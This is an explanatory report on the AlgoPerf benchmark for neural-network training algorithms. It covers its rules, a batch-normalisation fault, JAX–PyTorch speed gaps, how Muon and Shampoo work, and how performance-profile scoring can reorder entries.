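
Recent studies cover some of the tasks that AlgoPerf lacks. Kasimbeg and colleagues summarise a 2025 comparison by Schaipp on diffusion models for dynamical systems (systems that change over time). Diffusion models learn to generate data by removing noise, and in this comparison Muon and SOAP ended with substantially lower losses than AdamW. In 2026, Gorishniy and colleagues compared optimisers on 17 datasets of tabular data, such as the rows of a spreadsheet, and found that Muon did best most consistently. AdamW became a strong competitor when they averaged the network's parameters over the course of training.

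These results look better for Muon than its sixth place in AlgoPerf's 2026 round, but both studies compared the quality of the finished networks, whereas AlgoPerf measures how long training takes to reach a target. AlgoPerf's self-tuning rules also required one setting for all nine workloads, and Muon's low retention showed that it depends heavily on tuning for each task.

A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues is closer to AlgoPerf in its choice of tasks. It compared 23 optimisers on ResNet-50, a small Vision Transformer and a 60-million-parameter language model, and looked at how sensitive each was to the learning rate and the architecture. It did not require a single setting to work on every task, so an optimiser could do well in the study and still fail under AlgoPerf's self-tuning rules.

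## Separating the algorithm from the model, the software and the hardware

AlgoPerf fixes the network in each workload so that entrants compete only on the training algorithm. The organisers therefore have to decide which parts of a training program belong to the algorithm, which is sometimes unclear. Batch normalisation, for example, is a layer of the network, but researchers add it largely because it makes training easier. Software also complicates comparisons, because two programs that do the same arithmetic can run at very different speeds.

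### What entrants write

An entry is a small set of functions that the benchmark's own program calls during training. Dahl and colleagues specified four in 2023, and version 1 added a fifth.

| Function | What it controls |
|---|---|
| `update_params` | How the parameters change at each step, which includes the optimiser |
| `init_optimizer_state` | What the algorithm stores between steps, such as momentum, and how it sets up its learning-rate schedule |
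| `data_selection` | Which examples go into each batch |
| `get_batch_size` | How many examples a batch contains on each workload |
| `prepare_for_eval` (version 1 only) | Preparation for a validation measurement, such as switching to averaged parameters |

The benchmark supplies everything else, including the network, the data-loading code, the training loop and the clock. Dahl and colleagues give two reasons for these restrictions. Faster data loading would help any algorithm, so allowing it would hide which algorithm is better. Entrants who controlled the whole program could also tailor it to the known workloads.

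The fifth function is for methods that train one set of parameter values and evaluate another. Two entries in the first competition, for instance, averaged the network's parameters over recent steps and submitted the average for validation.

An entrant could use `data_selection` to present easy examples first or to repeat a batch while the next one loads. Kasimbeg and colleagues report that nobody in the first competition changed it significantly. The competition therefore provides very little evidence about data selection, although AlgoPerf counts it as part of the training algorithm.

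### What counts as the algorithm

As a rule of thumb, Dahl and colleagues count anything that someone could apply to a generic workload as part of the training algorithm and exclude anything that only makes sense for some workloads.

The rule is hardest to apply to regularisation. Dropout, for example, reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training. Entrants may set the dropout rate in networks that already have dropout layers, but they may not add such layers, because placing them requires knowing the architecture. They may add a penalty to the loss, such as one on the size of the parameters, if it works for any network.

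Data augmentation also reduces overfitting, by altering the training examples. A common method, flipping a photograph, makes no sense for a sentence, so entrants may not add any augmentation, though they may filter or reorder the examples. The rule thus classifies techniques by how widely they apply, and it can allow one technique but forbid another with the same purpose. If a new optimiser tends to overfit and would work best with stronger augmentation, its inventors cannot add it.

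Entrants may not add batch normalisation layers or move existing ones, but they may decide when these layers update their stored statistics. Some algorithms need this control. For example, an algorithm that tries several step lengths before choosing one should not let the rejected attempts affect the statistics.

An entry may use the shapes of the network's parameter arrays to save memory on large layers, or to apply Adam to one type of layer and SGD to another, but not to recognise a workload. Dahl and colleagues consider what information the code uses and how. For example, an entry may treat all convolutional layers in a certain way, but it may not rely on the workload being ResNet-50 on ImageNet. An acceptable entry should do something reasonable on a workload its author has never seen, without further engineering.

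Written rules cannot cover every trick, so a "spirit jury" decides whether an entry violates the purpose of the benchmark. Dahl and colleagues ruled out one trick in advance. The clock stops during validation, so an entry could start a long computation just before the clock stops and let it finish while the clock is off.

AlgoPerf's design assumes that the model and the algorithm are separable, which Dahl and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback. In their experiments in the previous section, moving a normalisation layer changed the gap between two optimisers, so the network's design and the optimiser can partly do the same job. Yet a researcher who develops a network and an optimiser together cannot enter the pair. Dahl and colleagues accept this because architectures were still changing quickly, and they thought general methods would be more useful than methods tied to one network.

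### A fault in the first Schedule-Free AdamW entry

Batch normalisation caused a problem that arose only when the model and the algorithm were combined. During training, each normalisation layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch. It also keeps running estimates of both for validation, when the result for one example should not depend on the others in its batch. These estimates are part of the model, but they are correct only for the parameter values at which the layer collected them.

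Most optimisers train and validate the network at the same parameter values. Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the decay schedule with averaging, keeps three versions of the parameters. The base version $z_t$ takes the optimiser's steps, $x_t$ is a running average of $z_t$, and the gradients come from a mixture of the two,

$$y_t = (1-\beta)\,x_t + \beta\, z_t.$$

Validation uses the parameters $x_t$, but in the first entry the normalisation layers collected their statistics at $y_t$. This mismatch badly damaged the network's accuracy on tasks that rely on batch normalisation. On ResNet-50, the validation results swung up and down instead of improving steadily.

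The second version avoids this, as Kasimbeg and colleagues describe, by stopping the layers from updating their estimates during ordinary training steps. Every third step, it runs the network once more at $x_t$, without calculating gradients, to collect the estimates there. Version 1 of AlgoPerf gave entrants the extra control over batch normalisation that this needed.

The ResNet-50 runs then became stable but still missed the target. The second version also changed where it applies weight decay and how it weights the average, so the fix to the statistics may not explain every difference between the two entries. Because of the fault, the first competition tested a version of Schedule-Free AdamW that did not fully match the published method.

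### The same network in JAX and PyTorch

Entrants may use either JAX or PyTorch, so the organisers had to write every workload twice. The two versions had to perform the same calculations and run about as fast as a skilled engineer could make them.

Meeting even the first requirement took care, because the frameworks have different defaults. For GELU, a common activation function, JAX uses an approximation and PyTorch uses the exact formula. The two add different small constants in layer normalisation. They also draw the starting parameters of linear layers from different distributions, and the team had to write JAX's initialisation for PyTorch by hand. The previous section showed that such details can change how optimisers compare.

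The same calculation can take longer in one software framework than in another. DeepSpeech uses LSTM layers, which process a recording one moment at a time. PyTorch ran these layers with a specialised GPU program, called a kernel, and Kasimbeg and colleagues found that the workload took half as long as in JAX. A PyTorch entry would therefore have looked twice as fast as the same algorithm in JAX, a difference as large as the speedup claimed for most of the new language-model optimisers discussed earlier. The team fixed this by using a similar kernel in JAX.

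On other workloads PyTorch was slower. Much of the fix was to use the compiler introduced with PyTorch 2.0, which translates large parts of a program into efficient GPU code instead of running it line by line. The team had to remove code that the compiler could not handle. They also found that compiling the loss function along with the network made several workloads much faster, although most tutorials mentioned compiling only the network.

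The table shows how long the same AdamW baseline would take in each framework before and after this work. The team projected these times from the first fifth of a run. A positive gap means PyTorch was slower.

| Workload | JAX before (min) | PyTorch before (min) | Gap | JAX after (min) | PyTorch after (min) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | 127 | 213 | 68% | 136 | 122 | −10% |
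| MRI reconstruction | 148 | 163 | 10% | 145 | 163 | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,047 | 1,174 | 12% | 1,063 | 1,135 | 7% |
| Vision Transformer | 1,290 | 1,260 | −2% | 1,378 | 1,253 | −9% |
| Conformer | 1,689 | 1,755 | 4% | 1,445 | 1,407 | −3% |
| DeepSpeech | 1,047 | 1,229 | 17% | 875 | 967 | 10% |
| Molecular properties | 306 | 398 | 30% | 399 | 445 | 12% |
| Translation | 804 | 972 | 21% | 782 | 792 | 1% |

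Kasimbeg and colleagues summarise this as gaps of up to 60% before and mostly within 12% after, though the gap on click prediction started slightly above 60%. On molecular properties, both frameworks became slower after the team updated the software and drivers, and the gap shrank because JAX slowed down more. The remaining gaps favour JAX on some workloads and PyTorch on others, so they partly cancel over the eight workloads. On a single workload, however, a 12% gap is as large as many of the differences between entries.

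Large speed gaps between JAX and PyTorch returned with version 1, which uses different GPUs. The second version of Schedule-Free AdamW ran in both frameworks with the same main settings. According to Kasimbeg and colleagues, its average step took about 2.4 times as long in PyTorch as in JAX on ResNet-50 and 1.7 times as long on the Vision Transformer. On DeepSpeech, the JAX version took more than five times as long as the PyTorch version, because the team had switched off the fast LSTM kernel after finding that it calculated gradients incorrectly. They are still investigating the other two gaps.

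These differences probably decided whether some entries could reach a target. All four entries that reached the Vision Transformer target used JAX, and both entries that reached the DeepSpeech target used PyTorch. The JAX version of Schedule-Free AdamW reached the Vision Transformer target in 88% of the time limit, but the same number of steps at the PyTorch version's speed would have taken about 150% of the limit. Slow steps may not be the only reason the PyTorch runs failed there, because they levelled off at about 65% accuracy, far below the target of 77%. Still, the 2026 ranking compares combinations of algorithm and framework, so comparisons between entries in the same framework are safer.

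### How Muon works and what its steps cost

Muon shows how much a method's speed can depend on its implementation. The parameters of a linear layer form a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. AdamW ignores this arrangement and treats every entry separately. Muon collects the layer's gradients $G_t$ in a momentum matrix,

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + G_t,$$

and then transforms the matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be written as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, which give the strength of the matrix along each pair of directions. When a few singular values are much larger than the rest, an ordinary momentum step moves the layer mostly along a few directions. Muon sets all the singular values to one. For $m \le n$, the update is

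$$O_t = UV^\top = (M_tM_t^\top)^{-1/2}M_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, O_t.$$

The layer then moves equally far along every direction, including those where the gradient is weak. Similarly, Adam moves each parameter by roughly the same amount on its first step.

Calculating $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates the result with a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It scales $M_t$ so that no singular value exceeds one, calls the result $X_0$, and repeats

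$$A_k = X_kX_k^\top, \qquad X_{k+1} = aX_k + (bA_k + cA_k^2)X_k.$$

Each repetition keeps the directions the same and changes every singular value $\sigma$ to $a\sigma + b\sigma^3 + c\sigma^5$. With the textbook coefficients $a = 15/8$, $b = -10/8$ and $c = 3/8$, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.79, then 0.98, then 1.00. Very small values need more repetitions. Muon's usual coefficients raise small values faster, but they bring the singular values only roughly to one.

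Forming $A_k$ takes $m^2n$ multiplications, squaring it takes $m^3$, and the last product takes another $m^2n$. One iteration therefore takes $2m^2n + m^3$ multiplications, the figure Kasimbeg and colleagues give.

Whether this slows training much depends on the rest of the step. Training a linear layer on one token takes about $3mn$ multiplications, so five iterations cost as much as training that layer on

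$$\frac{5(2m^2n+m^3)}{3mn} = \frac{5m}{3}\left(2+\frac{m}{n}\right)$$

extra tokens. For a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096, this is 3,840 tokens. In the reference version of Muon, every GPU repeats the whole calculation. If each GPU processes 100,000 tokens per step, the layer takes about 4% more arithmetic, but if it processes only 10,000, the extra is 38%.

The JAX entry used this version. Its steps took 1.96 times as long as the NAdamW baseline's on click prediction, 1.39 times as long on translation, 1.16 times as long on language modelling, and about as long on molecular properties. Entries choose their own batch sizes, so these ratios may reflect differences in batch size as well as Muon's extra arithmetic.

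The PyTorch entry sharded the work, dividing it among the GPUs. It sorted the matrices by how much computation they needed and assigned them to the GPUs in turn to balance the load. It sent results between GPUs while other work continued, and it ran the iterations in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic. Sharding helped most on click prediction and translation, where large linear layers take up much of the step. It made little difference on language modelling and molecular properties.

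AlgoPerf's rules allow this. Entrants may use the framework efficiently within their own functions, but they may not write a faster kernel for multiplying matrices, since that would benefit any entry. The rules also allow Muon to handle different parameters differently. Both entries used AdamW or NAdamW for embedding tables (which store a list of numbers for each token or category) and for parameters that do not form a matrix.

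The PyTorch entry scored 0.4231 and the JAX entry 0.2845. To find out why, Kasimbeg and colleagues tested combinations of framework, sharding and hyperparameter values.

| Framework | Sharding | Hyperparameters taken from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAX | No | JAX entry | 0.2845 |
| PyTorch | No | JAX entry | 0.2969 |
| PyTorch | Yes | JAX entry | 0.3137 |
| PyTorch | No | PyTorch entry | 0.3827 |
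| PyTorch | Yes | PyTorch entry | 0.4231 |

Switching to PyTorch added 0.012. The gains from sharding and from the PyTorch entry's better hyperparameters depended on which change was made first. Sharding added 0.017 with the JAX entry's hyperparameters and 0.040 with the PyTorch entry's, presumably because faster steps help a run reach its target in time only if its hyperparameters let it reach the target at all. The better hyperparameters added 0.086 without sharding and 0.109 with it. They accounted for 62% to 79% of the total improvement, and sharding for 12% to 29%.

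Kasimbeg and colleagues stress that matrix-based methods need better engineering to compete on training time. Their experiment supports this, but tuning affected Muon's score at least twice as much as engineering did. The PyTorch entry's values were better on only some workloads. The JAX entry reached higher accuracy on both image classifiers but levelled off below the target on molecular properties and translation.

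In large language models, dividing the work among GPUs is harder, but the extra arithmetic matters less. AdamW can update any slice of the parameters separately, so engineers can split them equally among the GPUs, whereas Muon needs the gradient of a whole layer. NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs and has adapted its training software for Muon, measured how much useful work each GPU did per second with either optimiser. Leaving out Muon's own arithmetic, the rate was about 2% lower than with AdamW for Kimi K2, a large open model that was trained with Muon, and about 4% lower for the smaller Qwen3 30B. With slowdowns this small, Muon reduces training time even if it saves only a modest share of the steps.

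### Benchmarks that draw the line elsewhere

In the closed division of MLPerf Training, the hardware and systems benchmark, entrants must train a given model with prescribed mathematics and compete to run it fastest. In version 6.0, for example, NVIDIA reported finishing the benchmark based on DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. Readers can learn a lot from such a result about the chips, the network between them and the software, but almost nothing about the optimiser. In the open division, entrants may also change the model and the training algorithm, so a fast time could come from either of these or from the software or hardware.

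The modded-nanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that produced Muon, also lets entrants change many things at once, including the network and the optimiser. Entrants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs until its loss on a fixed set of about ten million tokens of web text reaches 3.28, and the shortest time wins. Kasimbeg and colleagues criticise the contest for allowing combined changes, and because such short runs may not show how optimisers compare in longer training.

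The contest's record training time fell from 45 minutes to about three, according to *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, a project that rearranges the contest's improvements to isolate their effects. Only part of this speedup comes from training algorithms. The changes include newer versions of PyTorch and different networks, optimisers and hyperparameters, and their effects are hard to separate.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by each change in one period of 2025, totaling 28 seconds. If the changes are sorted by AlgoPerf's definitions, about 10.5 seconds came from changes to the network, such as removing a layer, 9 from engineering, and about 8 from the training algorithm, mostly from changes to batch sizes and to where in a document each training sequence starts. The only change to Muon's formula, a replacement for the Newton–Schulz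 iteration, saved an estimated one second.

Individual records show the same mixture. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the changes behind each record. A newer release of PyTorch saved 4.2 seconds. Replacing Muon with a variant called NorMuon saved 0.8 seconds, and then adjusting NorMuon's learning rate and step logic saved another 1.9 seconds.

Brunborg's own change is much larger than any of these. In October 2026 he reported cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the network retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. This sixfold speedup is slightly larger than that of all the earlier records on his list combined, which cut the time from 214.2 seconds to 39.9. It is a gain under the contest's goal, but it would not count as a better training algorithm in AlgoPerf, because the network no longer has to predict the text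 without help.

The speedrun also has an optimiser track that isolates the algorithm better. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) explains that entrants may change only the optimiser, the schedules, the parameters' starting values and some hyperparameters. The best human entry at the time needed 2,990 steps, and AI agents have since reached 2,726, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. However, the track counts steps and has no time limit, so the extra computation in a method like Muon does not count against an entry. An entrant could take the record with an optimiser that needed half as many steps, even if each step took ten times as long.

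## How times on many tasks become one score

After the training runs, the organisers have a table of each entry's time on each workload, with infinity wherever an entry missed the target. Dahl and colleagues note that this table is already useful to someone who cares about a single kind of task, but the organisers have to combine the times to name an overall winner.

The obvious ways to combine times across tasks have flaws, which Dolan and Moré described for mathematical optimisation software in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*. Adding up the times lets the longest tasks dominate. In AlgoPerf's first competition, the Vision Transformer task had ten times the time limit of click prediction, so it would have counted for far more. A total also requires a time for every task, even when a method fails. Leaving out tasks that some method failed is unfair to reliable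 methods, and any penalty time is arbitrary. Counting first, second and third places avoids both problems but ignores how far apart the times are. Dolan and Moré proposed the performance profile instead, and AlgoPerf uses it for its score.

### From times to a score

Let $t_{s,w}$ be the time that entry $s$ needs on workload $w$. Its performance ratio compares this with the fastest entry on the same workload:

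$$r_{s,w} = \frac{t_{s,w}}{\min_{s'} t_{s',w}}.$$

The fastest entry has a ratio of 1, an entry that takes twice as long has a ratio of 2, and one that misses the target has an infinite ratio. The performance profile is the share of the $n$ workloads on which the entry's ratio is at most $\tau$:

$$\rho_s(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{w : r_{s,w} \le \tau\}\big|.$$

An entry's profile rises in steps as $\tau$ increases. A step at $\tau = 2$, the example in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, means that the entry took exactly twice as long as the fastest one on some workload. The height at $\tau = 1$ is the share of workloads on which the entry was fastest.

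The benchmark score is the area under the profile from 1 to 4, divided by the width of that interval:

$$B_s = \frac{1}{3}\int_1^4 \rho_s(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

There is a simpler way to calculate it. A workload with ratio $r$ raises the curve by $1/n$ from $\tau = r$ onwards, which adds an area of $(4-r)/n$ if $r$ is below 4. The score is therefore an average of credits:

$$B_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{4-r_{s,w}}{3}\right).$$

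The fastest entry on a workload gets full credit, one that takes twice as long gets two thirds, and one that takes four times as long gets nothing, the same as one that fails. Being moderately slow lowers the score much less than failing does. An entry that takes twice as long as the fastest on all eight workloads scores 0.67, while one that is fastest on five and fails the other three scores 0.63.

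Dahl and colleagues call the limit of 4 somewhat arbitrary. They reason that if a specialised algorithm is four times as fast as any general one on some problem, practitioners will probably use it there, even if it is useful for little else.

### A third entrant can reverse the order of two others

Suppose two methods, A and B, compete on four workloads, and a third method, C, joins them later.

| Method | Workloads 1–3 | Workload 4 | Score without C | Score with C |
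|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour each | Fails | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 1.5 hours each | 1 hour | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| C | Fails all three | 0.25 hours | – | 0.25 |

Without C, A gets full credit on three workloads and none on the fourth. B gets $(4-1.5)/3 = 0.83$ on each of the first three and full credit on the fourth, so it wins by scoring well on all four. When C enters, B's ratio on the fourth workload rises from 1 to 4 and its credit there falls to zero. A now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C is useless on most of the workloads.

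Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, found the same effect in real data. They ran three programs on 207 least-squares problems. The program ma97 was fastest on 59% of the problems, diag on 34% and mi35 on the fewest. For ratios up to 5, mi35's profile was the lowest, so mi35 looked like the worst program. When they removed ma97 and redrew the profiles, mi35 was ahead of diag. They concluded that profiles show which method is best but cannot reliably rank the rest.

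Gould and Scott propose removing the leader, redrawing the profiles and repeating until two algorithms remain. *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam, 2018) averages the profiles from these successive rounds. Neither procedure fixes the example above, where B beats A when only those two are compared. A still comes first under Gould and Scott's procedure, and the averaged profiles give A 0.75 and B 0.69. Someone choosing between two algorithms should recalculate the scores with only those two.

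### When a time counts

AlgoPerf's original rules made entries depend on each other in a further way. Under the 2023 design, a time on a main workload counted only if the entry met four conditions:

1. It reached the target on the main workload within the time limit.
2. It took no more than four times as long there as the fastest entry.
3. It reached the target on the altered version of the workload within the time limit.
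4. It took no more than four times as long there as the fastest entry.

For the fourth condition, an entry could count as the fastest only if it also reached the main target. Otherwise, an algorithm that worked only on the altered version could have disqualified all the others.

The second condition has no effect on the score, because the credit has already fallen to zero at a ratio of 4. The fourth condition can remove a large credit all at once, as it did on the molecular task in the first competition. All eleven algorithms under external tuning reached the main molecular target, but only three received credit. CASPR Adaptive needed 12% of the time limit on both the main workload and its altered version. Three algorithms took more than four times as long as CASPR Adaptive on the main workload, and another five took more than four times as long on the altered version.

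Schedule-Free AdamW was among those five. It took 2.4 times as long as CASPR Adaptive on the main workload, which would have earned it about half the credit, but 5.1 times as long on the altered version, so it got no credit. Officially, it came second with 0.71, behind Distributed Shampoo with 0.78. Recalculating from the published times without CASPR Adaptive gives 0.81 for Schedule-Free AdamW and 0.80 for Distributed Shampoo. The published times have only two decimals, so this difference is too small to show which was better, but Distributed Shampoo's clear lead depended on including CASPR Adaptive, which finished eighth.

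Kasimbeg and colleagues observe that the four-times rule mattered mainly where the time limit was too long, and that shorter limits might make it redundant. But a very fast entry would still lower everyone else's ratio-based credit. In the 2026 round, the PyTorch version of Muon was so fast on the molecular task that the overall winner got only about a fifth of the credit there. Without that entry, the winner's score would have been about 0.63 instead of 0.57, though the order of the top three would have been the same.

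### Why average speedup is a poor substitute

An average speedup over the baseline avoids this problem, because a third entrant cannot change it. It is also easier to understand. Kasimbeg and colleagues calculated it for the first competition by dividing each entry's times by the baseline's and taking the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of $n$ numbers). If an entry missed a target, they assumed it would have reached it just after the time limit. They ignored results on the altered workloads.

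By this measure CASPR Adaptive came third, with 24% less training time than the baseline, although it had valid times on only four of the eight workloads. Without the molecular task, the reduction is 13%. CASPR Adaptive's failures had very little effect on its score. On click prediction, for example, the baseline took 94% of the time limit, so failing counted as being only 6% slower.

LAWA Queue, an entry that averages recent versions of the network's parameters, missed four of the eight targets but still appeared 8% faster than the baseline, which missed one. The self-tuning entry AdamG reached no targets and received a speedup of −294%. That number depends only on the time limits and the baseline's times, so shorter limits would have made AdamG look better.

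Some benchmarks use a mean despite these drawbacks. Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* reports a shifted geometric mean instead of performance profiles. This method adds a constant to every time before averaging and subtracts it afterwards, which reduces the influence of very short times. Whoever computes the mean must still choose what number to use for a failure.

### How stable the ranking is

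Dolan and Moré proved that if no ratio changes by more than $\epsilon$, the area under the profile changes by at most $\epsilon$. An AlgoPerf score therefore changes by at most $\epsilon/3$, so small timing errors have little effect on it. They also proved that a changed result on one workload, even from success to failure, moves an entry's profile by at most $1/n$. They concluded that profiles are insensitive to a few tasks if $n$ is reasonably large.

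With only eight workloads, a single workload can change a score by up to 0.125, more than the gap between the top two scores in the first competition. In the 2026 round, one workload could change a score by up to 0.11, while third and seventh place were only 0.06 apart.

The external-tuning winner of the first competition changed only when Kasimbeg and colleagues left out the molecular task. This follows from the score formula, because removing a workload on which an entry had credit $c$ changes its score from $B$ to $(8B-c)/7$. Schedule-Free AdamW had no credit on the molecular task, so its score rose, while Distributed Shampoo lost a credit of 0.83 and its score fell slightly.

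The middle of the ranking changed more. Generalized Adam, officially third, ranged from second to sixth depending on which workload was left out. The baseline ranged from fifth to eighth, and Amos from fifth to ninth. The competition separated strong entries from weak ones more reliably than it ordered those in between.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried limits other than 4 and found that most entries kept their ranks. With a limit of $R$, a workload earns a credit of $(R-r)/(R-1)$, so a higher limit penalizes slowness less and puts more weight on reaching the target at all. In the example with only A and B, B overtakes A once $R$ exceeds 2.5. In the first competition, Distributed Shampoo's lead over the runner-up, calculated from the published times with the other rules unchanged, would be about 0.02 with a limit of 2 and 0.11 with a limit of 10.

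### Comparing one year with another

Every score is relative to the other entries, so scores from different rounds are not comparable. In 2026, the organisers reran two self-tuning entries from the first competition. The NAdamW baseline's score fell from 0.82 to 0.45, and the original Schedule-Free AdamW's fell from 0.85 to 0.47. The algorithms had not become worse, but they faced different competitors on a different server, with new time limits and an additional workload. The baseline reached five of nine targets, compared with seven of eight in the first competition.

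The same caution applies to scores from separate studies. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues, 2025) used AlgoPerf's score to test methods that set their own learning rate. The best came slightly behind a NAdamW baseline. That comparison is valid within the study, but the scores cannot be compared with the competition's, partly because the study's workloads ran on Google's own chips.

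To measure progress from year to year, Dahl and colleagues proposed taking the geometric mean of the best entry's raw times:

$$G_s = \Big(\prod_{w} t_{s,w}\Big)^{1/n}.$$

If $G$ falls from 10 hours to 8, training takes 20% less time on average. Halving the time on a short workload lowers $G$ as much as halving it on a long one, and other entrants' results don't affect it. But a single missed target makes $G$ infinite, and no entry in either round reached every target. In practice, the organisers would have to leave out workloads or fill in the missing times, and $G$ would then have the same weakness as average speedup.

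Changing the hardware also changes $G$, even if the algorithm stays the same. Version 1 replaced eight V100 GPUs with four newer A100s. The table shows the self-tuning NAdamW baseline's times on four workloads, calculated from the published fractions and time limits.

| Workload | First competition (min) | 2026 round (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | 96 | 136 |
| MRI reconstruction | 32 | 27 |
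| Molecular properties | 142 | 68 |
| Translation | 674 | 250 |

The geometric mean of these times fell by about a third even though the algorithm had not improved. Dividing by a single factor for the new server would not correct this, because translation became 2.7 times as fast while click prediction became slower. Changes to the benchmark's software may also have contributed.

Dahl and colleagues therefore recommended rerunning the most important old entries on the new hardware, which allows a direct comparison of the two self-tuning winners. On the five workloads where both reached the target in 2026, the second version of Schedule-Free AdamW took about 8% less time on average than the first. If a missed target counts as the full time limit, the average reduction over all nine workloads is about 6%. Results varied widely by task. The new version took 48% less time on translation but 76%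 more on the molecular task.

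## Which algorithms won, and by how much

Dahl and colleagues compared eight optimisers in the 2023 baseline experiments, and NAdamW scored highest. They treated it as the provisional best method, and the organisers made it the baseline that entrants in the first competition had to beat.

MLCommons could score 15 of the competition's 18 submissions, ten under external tuning and five under self-tuning. Adding a NAdamW baseline to each ruleset brought the total to 17 algorithms. Kasimbeg and colleagues count 3,850 training runs for external tuning and 420 for self-tuning. Together the runs took about 49,240 hours, equivalent to running one eight-GPU server for more than five and a half years. The team suggests running each study three times instead of five, which would reduce the computation by 40%.

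Five external-tuning entries beat the baseline (MLCommons announced four, but its table lists five). Only one self-tuning entry did. Researchers at Meta won both rulesets, in one case with a colleague from Samsung. The Distributed Shampoo team received $25,000, but nobody received the self-tuning prize, because the rules required that a second entry, from people who shared no affiliation with the working group's chairs, also beat the baseline.

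### How Distributed Shampoo works

AdamW scales each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's own gradient. It ignores any tendency of the gradients of different parameters to rise and fall together. A more complete method would track the average product of every pair of gradients,

$$A_t = \beta_2 A_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t g_t^\top,$$

and multiply the gradient by $A_t^{-1/2}$. This is impractical for a real network. A layer of 1,024 by 4,096 has 4.2 million parameters, so its $A_t$ would have 17.6 trillion entries.

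Shampoo approximates this matrix with two much smaller ones for each layer. If $G_t$ is the layer's gradient, written as a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then

$$L_t = \beta_2 L_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, G_tG_t^\top, \qquad R_t = \beta_2 R_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, G_t^\top G_t,$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta_t\, L_t^{-1/4}\, G_t\, R_t^{-1/4}.$$

$L_t$ records how the gradients of different rows vary together, and $R_t$ does the same for columns. These matrices, called preconditioners, have 17.8 million entries in total in the example.

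Both matrices grow with the square of the gradient, so two inverse fourth roots together cancel the gradient's overall size, as Adam's square root does. For a layer with a single parameter, $L_t = R_t = v_t$, and the step is $g_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, which is Adam without momentum. Shampoo is also closely related to Muon. If $L_t$ and $R_t$ contained only the current gradient $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, the step would be

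$$(U\Sigma^{-1/2}U^\top)(U\Sigma V^\top)(V\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top) = UV^\top,$$

which is Muon's update without the momentum. Shampoo differs by averaging over many past gradients before it calculates the roots.

Calculating the roots takes a lot of computation, so the winning entry did it only once every 100 steps. It also divided the work among the GPUs, each of which calculated the updates for some of the parameters and then shared its results with the others. Shi, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe this program in *A Distributed Data-Parallel PyTorch Implementation of the Distributed Shampoo Optimizer*. Each of its steps takes at most 10% longer than a step of an Adam-like optimiser. The extra memory is 4 to 7 times the size of the model, compared with 2 to 3 times for Adam-like methods. In the developers' own test on ResNet-50, Shampoo needed 60 passes through the data to match the accuracy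 that Nesterov momentum reached in 90. Training was 1.35 times as fast, a little less than the 1.5 times implied by the number of passes alone.

### Shampoo's dependence on Adam

The winning entry used Shampoo only for the direction of each layer's update. It took the length from Adam, a technique called grafting:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta_t\,\frac{\|U_t^{\text{Adam}}\|}{\|U_t^{\text{Shampoo}}\|}\,U_t^{\text{Shampoo}}.$$

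Here $U_t$ is the update each method proposes for the layer, and $\|\cdot\|$ is its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues (2025) investigated in *Purifying Shampoo* why this helps. One reason is that Shampoo's steps have different lengths in layers of different sizes. Suppose the entries of a layer's gradient are independent, average zero and have typical size $s$. Then $L_t$ is about $ns^2$ times the identity matrix and $R_t$ about $ms^2$ times. Adam's update is roughly $G/s$, and Shampoo's is

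$$\frac{G/s}{(mn)^{1/4}}.$$

Shampoo's step is 45 times shorter than Adam's for the 1,024 by 4,096 layer but only 8 times shorter for a 64 by 64 layer, so a single learning rate cannot correct both. The other reason is that roots calculated up to 100 steps ago may no longer match the size of the current gradients.

Eschenhagen and colleagues tested this on Imagewoof, a small set of dog photographs. With roots refreshed every 100 steps and no grafting, Shampoo did worse than AdamW at every combination of learning rate and $\epsilon$ they tried, and many runs diverged. Refreshing the roots at every step made up for the missing grafting on a Vision Transformer but not on a convolutional network, and it would be too slow in practice.

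SOAP, one of the optimisers in the language-model comparisons, solves this more cleanly. It uses $L_t$ and $R_t$ only to choose a set of directions, then scales the gradient along those directions with an Adam-style average that it updates at every step. In the Imagewoof tests, Shampoo with this correction reached a lower training loss than Shampoo with grafting. Two members of the winning team worked on this study, so the evidence that the entry relied on Adam comes partly from its own developers.

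### A margin of 28 per cent

Kasimbeg and colleagues report that Distributed Shampoo was 27.87% faster than the external-tuning baseline, by which they mean that it took 27.87% less time. That makes it 1.39 times as fast. The table shows where the saving came from. Its minutes are calculated from the published fractions and time limits.

| Workload | Shampoo (min) | NAdamW baseline (min) | Time saved | Fastest entry |
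|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | 83 | 121 | 31% | Shampoo |
| MRI reconstruction | 22 | 34 | 35% | CASPR Adaptive and Schedule-Free AdamW |
| ResNet-50 | Missed | Missed | – | Generalized Adam |
| Vision Transformer | 556 | 1,176 | 53% | Shampoo |
| Conformer (speech) | 794 | 916 | 13% | Amos |
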